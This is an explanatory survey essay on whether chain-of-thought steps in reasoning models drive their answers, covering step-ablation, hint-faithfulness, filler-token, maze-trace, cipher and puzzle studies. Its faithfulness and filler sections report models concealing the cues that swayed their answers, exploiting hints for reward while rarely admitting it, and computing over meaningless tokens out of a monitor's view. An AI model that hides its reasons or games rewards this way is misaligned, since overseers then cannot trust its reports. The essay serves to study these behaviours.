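| Changed | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

This step would score 0.11. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moves the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. On problems from MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

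Decorative steps were mixed in with steps that mattered. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks in which the model appeared to verify its work but would have given the same answer whatever the result. Only a few steps had very large effects. In a 7-billion-parameter model working on AIME problems, 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7.

The score probably overstates how many steps are useless. Early in a long solution, a model may be unable to give the final answer whatever the current step contains. The step then scores close to zero even if all the later steps build on it. This would also explain why later steps scored higher on average. A capable model may also notice the wrong numbers that the test introduces and continue with the right ones, as the larger models did on GSM8K.

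Deleting steps gives better evidence that many are dispensable. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains and asked for the answer again, accuracy on MATH stayed close to its original level. It fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead. The model therefore didn't need the low-scoring steps to get the answer from a finished solution, though it may have needed them to write the rest of that solution.

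They therefore also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. Its solutions to MATH problems shrank from an average of 732 tokens to 488, and accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but the new solutions are about 67% as long as the old ones, so fine-tuning shortened them by about a third.

### The sentences that set the course

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with early steps by letting the model finish. They took a chain, went back to the start of one sentence, and had the model write the rest again 100 times. They compared the final answers from runs that kept the sentence with those from runs where the model replaced it with something different in meaning. If the answers differed a lot, the sentence was important.

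Which sentences appeared to matter depended on the method. When the team cut the chain off and forced an answer, calculations had the largest effect. When the model could continue, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of doubt, including those where the model reversed an earlier conclusion. The answer still depends on the calculations, but once the model has decided how to solve a problem, it will probably do them however the next sentence begins.

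One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Checking the multiplication of 5 by 4 would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the method. A sentence that questions the method can therefore improve the answer more than further correct arithmetic.

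The model's attention patterns give some support to this. Certain attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. But the correlation between how much attention a sentence received and how much it affected later sentences was only 0.22. The main results also come from only 20 chains by one model with 14 billion parameters. The team chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and a single sentence would be less able to change the answer on problems with a more certain outcome.

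### Do the steps mention what swayed the answer?

The steps can influence an answer and still leave out the main reason for it. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding misleading cues to prompts. Some prompts contained solved examples that favoured a particular answer, for instance by always putting the correct one in the same position. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answers followed the cue, but its chain of thought gave a different explanation and did not mention the cue.

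Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had influenced the model. Overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The chains that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

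Young repeated the test with 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. One kind gave an answer the user seemed to favour, and another presented the answer as information the model should not have had. The hints influenced about 29% of the answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and type of training predicted this rate better than size did.

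Small differences between models mean little here, because it is often unclear whether a chain has acknowledged a hint. In other work on the same answers, Young found that three ways of classifying the answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. But that difference is much too small to explain a gap of 50 points between two models.

Young also searched for words that indicate an acknowledgment of the hint, which appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final replies. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and suppress it in their replies. A simpler explanation is that replies are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who can read only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

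Reasoning models do seem to be better at this than other models. Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mentioned misleading cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training. They tentatively suggest that rewarding correct answers by fixed rules encourages faithful reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning has this effect. According to Young's summary of the Anthropic results, rewarding correct answers improved faithfulness modestly and then stopped helping. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

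### A hint needs no working, but a long calculation does

One objection to these tests is that they use an influence the model doesn't need to write down. If the question includes the words "I think the answer is C", a single forward pass can make C more probable. But when a calculation needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down its intermediate results. Scott Emmons and colleagues make this argument. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) report in *Reading Between the Dots* that Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor on tasks that require a chain of thought, unless they get significant help.

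The experiments with sums support this, since models relied more on their steps when there was more to add. So does Kurtulush's 2026 finding that direct answers were much less accurate on mathematics problems that need many steps. But GPT-6 Astra's much better direct answers suggest that the line between the two kinds of task moves as models improve.

A necessary chain can also be incomplete. A model may need to write out a calculation to get a number, yet not mention that a remark by the user determined which quantity it calculated. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a hint points to the correct answer, the model can give a sound derivation without mentioning the hint.

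*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the way hint tests define faithfulness, arguing that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. To test this, the researchers took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots, leaving the hint in the question. If the model's answer changed, they counted the chain as faithful, because it had contributed to the answer.

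This is a reasonable test of whether the chain had an effect, but it doesn't make the omission harmless. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for C, and the argument then makes it choose C. The chain would pass the test with the dots because it affected the answer, but a reader who wanted to know why the model preferred C would not find the hint in it.

### What a row of dots can do

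Early evidence suggests that intermediate steps help because of their content, not their number or exact wording. The network does some computation at every token, so extra tokens could help even if they were meaningless. But dots did not improve PaLM's or LaMDA's answers in 2022, and Lanham and colleagues found no gain on any of their eight tests when they replaced the chain with dots. Accuracy stayed nearly the same when another model reworded the steps.

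In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that filler tokens, meaningless tokens written in place of a chain of thought, can work in principle. One of their tasks gives the model a list of short digit strings and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three strings add up to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and the second digits to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, and 10 counts as 0 when the carry is ignored.

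Dots can help because the sums don't depend on one another:

1. In one layer, each dot collects two of the strings and adds them. One dot adds 05 and 75, another adds 05 and 22, and so on.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks for a third string that brings its sum to zero.
3. When the model predicts the answer, it checks whether any dot has found one.

A small model with 34 million parameters learned to do the task perfectly with dots. Models without dots still had low accuracy on the longer lists, even after five times as many training steps.

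The model learned this from training data that contained both dots and chains listing the sum of every pair, so it could learn a method that works in parallel. When the training chains were more like ordinary reasoning, with later steps that used earlier results, the model did not learn to use dots. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

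Filler also has a theoretical limit. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so unlike a written number, it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. More dots let a model do more computations in parallel, but not more in sequence. With a polynomial number of dots, a transformer can still solve only problems in TC0. If the standard conjecture is true, that excludes tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements.

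Since then, large models have started to benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt's tests showed this for commercial models. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 34% on questions that combine three facts was its result with 300 counting tokens in the prompt, and without them it got 18%. Brauer and colleagues found gains in two large models with public parameters, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
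|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% / 72% | not reported |
| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% / 24% | 27% / 36% |
| The last letter of the name of a state's capital | 61% / 70% | 69% / 75% |
| A short system of equations | 31% / 61% | 18% / 36% |

Each row shows one example from a larger set of questions. Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well. On the first task, scrambling the numbers or letters lowered the score by about 10 points, perhaps because the scrambled order distracted the model. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model had no question to work on yet. Another model, a Qwen 3 with 480 billion parameters, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

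The models could also write the filler themselves instead of being given it in the prompt. After a few examples and an instruction not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. It solved 45.8% of the equations when it counted to 25 before answering, compared with 28.7% without filler.

These results contradict the earlier view that large models can't use meaningless tokens. They show that a model can compute something alongside text unrelated to it. William Merrill, who worked on the 2024 study, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee" that a chain of thought has to mean anything. But the results don't make written steps redundant, because the tasks need only a few operations and both models still got many of the equations wrong.

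### Steps that belong to a different maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested steps that, unlike dots, have a meaning but belong to another problem. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned from the correct path alone. Others learned from a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze, followed by the correct path. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of a different maze but still had its own correct path.

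They later ran the same comparison on Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, with the search records written out in sentences. All the models in this table trained on the same type of maze. The second type of maze has longer corridors and fewer branches.

| Steps in the training data | Small model, same type of maze | Small model, new type | Qwen3-8B, same type | Qwen3-8B, new type |
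|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| From another maze | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Small models trained on irrelevant (shuffled) steps did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and both did far better than models trained without steps. When the training mazes had open areas and loops, the models trained on shuffled steps did much better than those trained on correct ones, scoring 89.1% against 56.2% on new mazes of that kind. A program that checked the steps confirmed that the models trained on shuffled steps never described a valid search of the maze they were given.

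It is unclear why irrelevant steps helped so much. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than correctness, because accuracy fell when they shuffled some of the records but recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. If every record is irrelevant, a model can learn to ignore its contents and find the path from the maze. The record might still serve as filler that gives the model more computation before it answers. The experiment didn't include meaningless tokens of the same length, so it can't confirm this.

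Even the small models trained on correct records did not always follow them. On the hardest mazes, only about half of the correct paths came after a valid search. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the path, sometimes lowered the share of correct paths that came after valid steps. In the model trained on open mazes, that share fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, while accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%.

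The results for Qwen3-8B don't support extending the main finding to larger models. The paper says its findings can generalise because the model trained with irrelevant steps did far better than the untrained one, which solved 1.3% of the mazes. But the proper comparison is with the model trained on paths alone, and irrelevant steps gave no gain over that in either column. Correct steps added 21 points on the new type of maze, so their meaning did matter for this model. On open, cave-like mazes, however, the version trained without any steps did best.

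A search record is also very different from a chain of thought in ordinary language. The small models had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens and were trained on a single task, whereas a large model is trained on many worked solutions in which the steps lead to the answer. Conditioning on the meaning of the steps should therefore help it predict the answer.

### What researchers see inside the model

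Interpretability research tries to read what a network is computing from its internal numbers. Brauer and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. It takes the list of numbers for one token at a middle layer, treats it as if it had come from the top layer, and shows which token the network would predict from it. They applied it to DeepSeek V3 as it solved systems of equations in three ways:

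- **Direct answer.** The intermediate values appeared one after another at the position of the answer, the first ones in lower layers and the result in higher ones.
- **Dots.** The same values appeared in the same order of layers, but spread out over the positions of the dots.
- **Written steps.** Each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

With written steps, the text matched what the model was computing at that point. The model did not seem to work everything out before writing the steps. With dots, it did something closer to answering directly with more room to compute. These results are averages over 500 problems per condition, and the examples made the model write its steps in a fixed format. The logit lens can also miss values that a network stores in some other form.

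To test whether the model used the values it computed over the dots, the team gave it pairs of problems that differed only in the fact to recall, then copied the numbers stored at the dots from the first problem into the second. On average, the first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the second. In 13% of cases, it became the model's answer. The values stored at the dots therefore affected the result, even though a reader would have seen only dots.

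The method also showed where some of the calculations failed. When the model added two recalled numbers and got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still visible over the dots but the correct sum never appeared, so the error was in the addition and not the recall.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which the text contains the right reasoning but the model does not use it. They introduced errors into the earlier steps of a chain and left a correct check after them. In some cases the model still gave the wrong answer. The researchers then shifted the network's internal numbers at the tokens of the check towards the pattern typical of steps that influence the answer. This made the model follow the check and correct its answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

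## Do learned reasoning steps carry over to unfamiliar problems?

Language models can apply learned steps to problems they have never seen, but often less accurately when a problem looks unlike their training text. In 2024, GPT-4 decoded a common cipher better than a rarer one, even though the rarer one takes less counting. Small models trained only on letter puzzles failed when familiar operations were combined in a new way. Since then, models have solved open mathematical problems, so they cannot simply be repeating complete solutions. But a new proof doesn't show that a model can carry out a long, known procedure without mistakes, and the main experiments on that question used models older than today's best.

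### Decoding a word one letter at a time

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. To decode "FDW" with a shift of three, move each letter back three places:

- F → E → D → C
- D → C → B → A
- W → V → U → T

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked models to decode shift ciphers, which move each letter of a word forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. They chose this task because it separates how hard a problem is from how often it appears in training text. Larger shifts take more counting to decode, up to 13. Beyond that, counting forward is quicker, since going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. A shift of 13 therefore takes the most counting, but it is also by far the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers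 and puzzle answers. A model that makes occasional counting errors should do worst at 13, while one that relies on memory should do best there.

GPT-4 showed signs of both. With no written steps, it got almost nothing right at most shifts. When it decoded one letter per line, it averaged 32%. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as counting errors would predict, but it jumped at 13. It also depended on the answer. The researchers used seven-letter strings ranging from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", with 100 strings for each cell below:

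| Shift | Places to count per letter | Common words | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 53% | 8% |
| 13 | 13 | 70% | 26% |

The final answer often didn't match the letters GPT-4 had written. If the letters spell "STAZ", for example, a model may answer "STAY" because it is a more likely word. For common words with a shift of 13, 55 of the 100 answers were right even though the written letters contained a mistake. This happened for only 19 of the nonsense strings, where a preference for real words usually leads away from the correct answer.

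When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and showed GPT-4 the arithmetic, it was nearly perfect at every shift, so it could carry out a procedure that solves all of these ciphers. Spelling out the same arithmetic for letters improved its accuracy, but its accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13.

In another test, GPT-4 had to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. One version of the prompt asked it to think of the letter without writing it down. In both versions, accuracy fell to about the level without steps, and the model often answered with words related to the prompt, such as "encryption", so it needed the intermediate results in its context. Mistakes in the prompt's worked example made little difference, apparently because the model took the format from the example but had learned how to decode in training.

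Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combined memorisation with a noisy, probabilistic form of genuine reasoning. This fits the results better than memorisation alone, which would not explain why accuracy fell as the amount of counting increased.

Training for reasoning reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave similar ciphers to o1-preview. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. It did equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the output was probable, but worse with 12 when the output was improbable. On some rare tasks that it handled almost perfectly, such as forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, it used far more reasoning tokens than on the common version. All these figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, and current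 models may do much better.

### Models that learned only letter puzzles

Outside researchers don't know exactly what text GPT-4 learned from, so they can only estimate how familiar a problem is to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on two operations. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem gives the model a string and two operations to apply. The model writes the string after the first operation and then the final answer.

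| Test problems | Steps and answer all correct |
|---|---|
| Combinations from the training data | 100% |
| A new combination of operations from the training data | 0.01% |
| One operation missing from the training data | 0% |
| Both operations missing from the training data | 0% |
| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters, after training on 4 | 0% |

The mistakes followed the training data closely. One model had learned only to shift each letter by 13 places and then move the first letter to the end. When asked to shift HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first shift, but then moved the first letter to the end and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because two shifts of 13 cancel out. Another model had learned the two operations in one order and was tested on the reverse order. It wrote the wrong intermediate string every time but always gave the right answer, because the order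 doesn't affect the result.

These models had learned whole sequences rather than operations they could recombine. But their training did little to encourage recombination, since they had seen only three of the four possible pairs before the test on a new combination, far less variety than in the text a large model learns from. They also adapted quickly when the researchers fine-tuned them on data in which only about 0.015% of the examples were of the new kind. Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen. The small number of examples needed could equally mean that the models had already learned most of what the new task required.

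The paper's theorem doesn't settle this. It says that, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2 × B × Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 to 1. If none of the test problems occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. The error can never exceed B anyway, so the theorem is compatible with perfect accuracy on new combinations as well as with complete failure.

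In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke objects that we can learn little about large models from one with about 600,000 parameters. He also argues that the task is computation rather than reasoning, because there is only one way to proceed. Reasoning models often try an approach, write "wait" and switch to another, which these puzzles never require.

The objection about size is weaker against the current version of the paper, which includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B. On new combinations, Llama got 8.5% right and Qwen 0.01%. After training on problems with two operations, both solved all problems of that length, but none with one operation and almost none with three. However, both models had given random answers to such problems before fine-tuning, so the test shows how they generalised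 from a narrow set of new examples, not how well their broad training transfers. Length isn't always a barrier either, since the models that Tong and colleagues trained on short logical proofs did well on many statements with longer proofs.

Goedecke's other objection limits the conclusion more. The experiment shows that written steps can come from copying a familiar sequence, but it can't establish whether a large model that can compare approaches and check its results has the same limitation.

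### Apple's puzzles and the collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested large models on puzzles that can grow while their rules stay the same. The team, at Apple, used four of them:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves |
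| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 trips for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

The team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero with or without reasoning. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

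The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes even when they were given the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and only had to follow it.

The number of moves alone doesn't explain where the models failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and could make over 100 correct moves with ten disks. But in River Crossing with three pairs, it went wrong after about four trips. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. That is plausible but untested. The puzzles also require different methods, since a simple rule gives every move in Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires searching for trips that keep everyone safe.

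### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) blames the models' failures on the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to Apple written mostly by Claude Opus. Its clearest point is that Apple marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution.

Lawsen also argues that the models stopped because the answers were too long. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks would exceed 64,000 tokens. Some models wrote that they would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

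In a revised version, Apple's team removed the impossible crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main results still hold, because the models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs and at Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks. Solving Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the token limit and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. But stopping early to save space would leave the list of moves unfinished, and doesn't explain an illegal move near the start.

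The program is also weak evidence about unfamiliar problems. Programs for Tower of Hanoi are standard textbook examples, so a model can write one from memory. The program does show that the models could state the procedure they failed to carry out move by move. Apple's team replies that it wanted to test whether models can follow logical steps themselves, which a program would not show.

Researchers in Spain repeated some of Apple's tests, including Tower of Hanoi with Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Decoder, they largely confirmed Apple's observations but attributed the failures partly to the prompts and task design, not only to a lack of reasoning ability.

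### A sudden collapse from small errors

A model's accuracy can drop sharply as problems get longer, even if its ability to carry out each step stays the same. Suppose a model follows the right procedure for Tower of Hanoi but gets one move in a thousand wrong. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the model's accuracy falls from 88% with seven disks to 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

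Apple's team tested whether random sampling caused such errors by having R1 always take its most probable token. R1 then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% under random sampling. Random sampling therefore did not cause the collapse, but the network could still make errors by giving a wrong move the highest probability.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that such errors come from attention. At each step, the model should use only a few tokens, but it also picks up a little from irrelevant ones. In a long text, these small disturbances can add up until a wrong token becomes the most probable. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When there are two ways, it becomes

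accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, a value chosen only for illustration, accuracy stays high for a while and then drops quickly:

| Length of the task | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |

They tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1. One task asked for the first moves of Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, whose labels they shuffled so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. The prompt told the model to choose the disk for each move by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, for example, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched the formula well.

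They take this as evidence of accumulated errors rather than failed reasoning. The fit supports that explanation but doesn't prove the mechanism, because a version of the formula with independent disturbances fits about as well. Accumulated errors alone also don't explain why, in Apple's results, models write less on harder puzzles, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails within 50 moves with 12 disks when it manages more than 100 with 10.

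Another result suggests that models may not always use the same method. In ordinary addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers and did not fit the formula. When the prompt made it add digit by digit, its accuracy did fit. Raju and Netrapalli think the model had been using different methods for different lengths. If so, the model could use a reliable method but did not always do so.

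### Do newer models still collapse?

Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong" and attributed them to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models. He said in 2026 that GPT-5.5 and later models do not have the problem, and that it would be interesting to revisit the tests. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the tests on those models.

The closest published tests do not quite cover unfamiliar problems. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report high accuracy on small puzzles and abrupt drops on larger ones, often of more than 50 points. Writing out more reasoning did not reliably help.

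Utsho and colleagues had predicted that a model executing a real algorithm would decline gradually, while one matching patterns would collapse. But by their own formula for Tower of Hanoi, a model with a constant error rate per move would also collapse, as in the example with one mistake per thousand moves. The drop shows that the models were unreliable on long solutions, but not whether they were executing an algorithm or matching patterns.

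Other results suggest that newer models can handle longer or more complex problems. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro solved the Blocks World problems by listing the blocks that stood in the way and dealing with them in order. Its reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan instead of shrinking. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, many times the length at which the models in Apple's study failed. But each step in that test only required looking up a number and adding it, which is simpler than keeping track of three stacks of disks.

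### New proofs and known procedures

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

A model that solves an open problem can't have copied the complete solution, because none existed. So the strongest form of the replay claim, that models only reproduce whole chains from training, is false for the models that produced these results. Zhao and colleagues' small models could not combine two known operations in a new way, but a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades needs at least a new combination of ideas. The small models' failure is therefore not a general limit on systems that learn to predict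 text.

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group objects to calling chains of thought "thoughts", makes a weaker claim. He told Quanta Magazine that models probably do something between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. In his view, they put together a plausible result from many examples of written steps, and a check then confirms it. New proofs don't refute this claim, because people also build proofs from known methods. To test it, researchers would have to find out which parts of a proof had close counterparts in the training text. That is harder for the unit distance problem because OpenAI published only a summary of the model's chain, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

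Proofs also provide little evidence of how reliably a model carries out a known procedure. A model that rarely finds a valid proof can try hundreds of times, and a checker can discard the failures. In a long procedure, by contrast, a single uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. The unit distance proof reportedly took a single attempt, but one success on one problem isn't enough to estimate how often the model would succeed.

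Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab obtained results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that AI systems should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call this reasoning. The newest models come close on short tasks, as Gemini 4 Carbon did in Google's 2026 test of easy tasks. For procedures with hundreds or thousands of steps, a model can often write a program and run it, which avoids most of these errors. It is still unclear how far the newest models can get without running a program. Researchers could help answer this by testing current models on Apple's puzzles with shuffled labels and recording the first wrong move as well as the final score.

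## Is "simulated reasoning" the right description?

"Simulated reasoning" is a fair name for a chain of thought if it means that the model learned to write such text by imitating people who reason. It is misleading if it means that no reasoning takes place, because an imitation of reasoning may also be reasoning, just as a simulated addition gives a real sum. Critics use the phrase for several claims, some better supported by the evidence than others. Whether the phrase fits also depends on what reasoning requires, which philosophers disputed long before language models existed.

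### From simulated writers to simulated reasoning

The phrase "simulated reasoning" fits an older idea, that a language model simulates the people who wrote its training text. A model that has learned to predict internet text continues a physics lecture roughly as a physicist would and a ghost story roughly as a novelist would. A pseudonymous writer called Janus proposed this idea in 2022, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed it in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They call the network, together with the software that samples its tokens, a "simulator", and the characters in the text "simulacra". One network can produce characters who contradict each other, so they warn against mistaking a character's beliefs or goals for those of the network.

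In simulated reasoning, the text develops step by step, and the network supplies the rule for how it continues. This doesn't mean that the network contains a working model of a physicist's brain.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object keeps it in mind while answering. A chatbot can play without choosing an object, giving answers that fit its earlier ones and, when the player gives up, naming something that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy remedy: let the model record its object in a monologue that the player can't see. A chain of thought similarly records the intermediate results of a calculation.

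The simulator view fits reasoning models less well. Shanahan and colleagues limited their discussion to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers whether or not a person would have written the steps. During this training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero began mixing English and Chinese in its chains, which most people don't do when they write out a proof.

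Journalists soon applied the word to these models. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, ITdaily's *OpenAI announces new reasoning models* used "simulated reasoning" to name a method that goes beyond the thinking power of simple language models. By August 2025, journalists were using the phrase sceptically. Slashdot's *LLMs' 'Simulated Reasoning' Abilities Are a 'Brittle Mirage,' Researchers Find* quotes the phrase "so-called simulated reasoning models" from an Ars Technica report on the study of letter puzzles by Zhao, Tan and colleagues. That team called language models "sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text", according to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*.

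### Three claims under one name

People who call a chain of thought simulated may mean any of these:

- **It imitates how reasoning reads.** Models learned the style from worked solutions, so this is largely true. It leaves open whether the steps are any good.
- **It is not the real process.** The steps look like the route to the answer, but something else produced the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the steps, and the results depend on the task and the model.
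- **The model doesn't understand what it writes.** This is the hardest claim to test, because people disagree about what would count as understanding.

A pupil who has memorised a proof can write valid steps without understanding them. A chess master who sees a good move at once may understand the position very well, yet give a false account of how they found it. So evidence of valid steps, of understanding, or of an accurate account of one's own thinking is not automatically evidence of the other two.

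### What follows from training on prediction?

Predicting text well can require calculation, which weakens the argument that a language model's reasoning is simulated because the model only predicts text. The training objective scores the model's predictions but doesn't specify how the network must produce them. Some text is also much harder to predict than to write. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each product of two primes comes before the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. The person who wrote the list could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that has read only the product has to factor it to predict what follows. The objective doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do this.

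Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he finds it implausible that a language model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving the solution, because that is much harder than guessing the solution.

This objection is a good one against the idea that a chain of thought reports on reasoning that has already happened inside the network. It is weaker if writing the steps is part of the calculation. A model that writes 23 − 20 = 3 and then uses the 3 doesn't need to solve the whole problem before it starts writing. Brauer and colleagues saw something like this in DeepSeek V3, where each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down.

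### Steps that need not mean anything

Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether someone can logically follow how the question and the steps lead to the answer. For them, it isn't enough that the steps affect the answer, because any text in the context changes the probabilities of later tokens. They don't base their case on differences between models and people, and they say "human-like reasoning" is hard to pin down and isn't their main concern.

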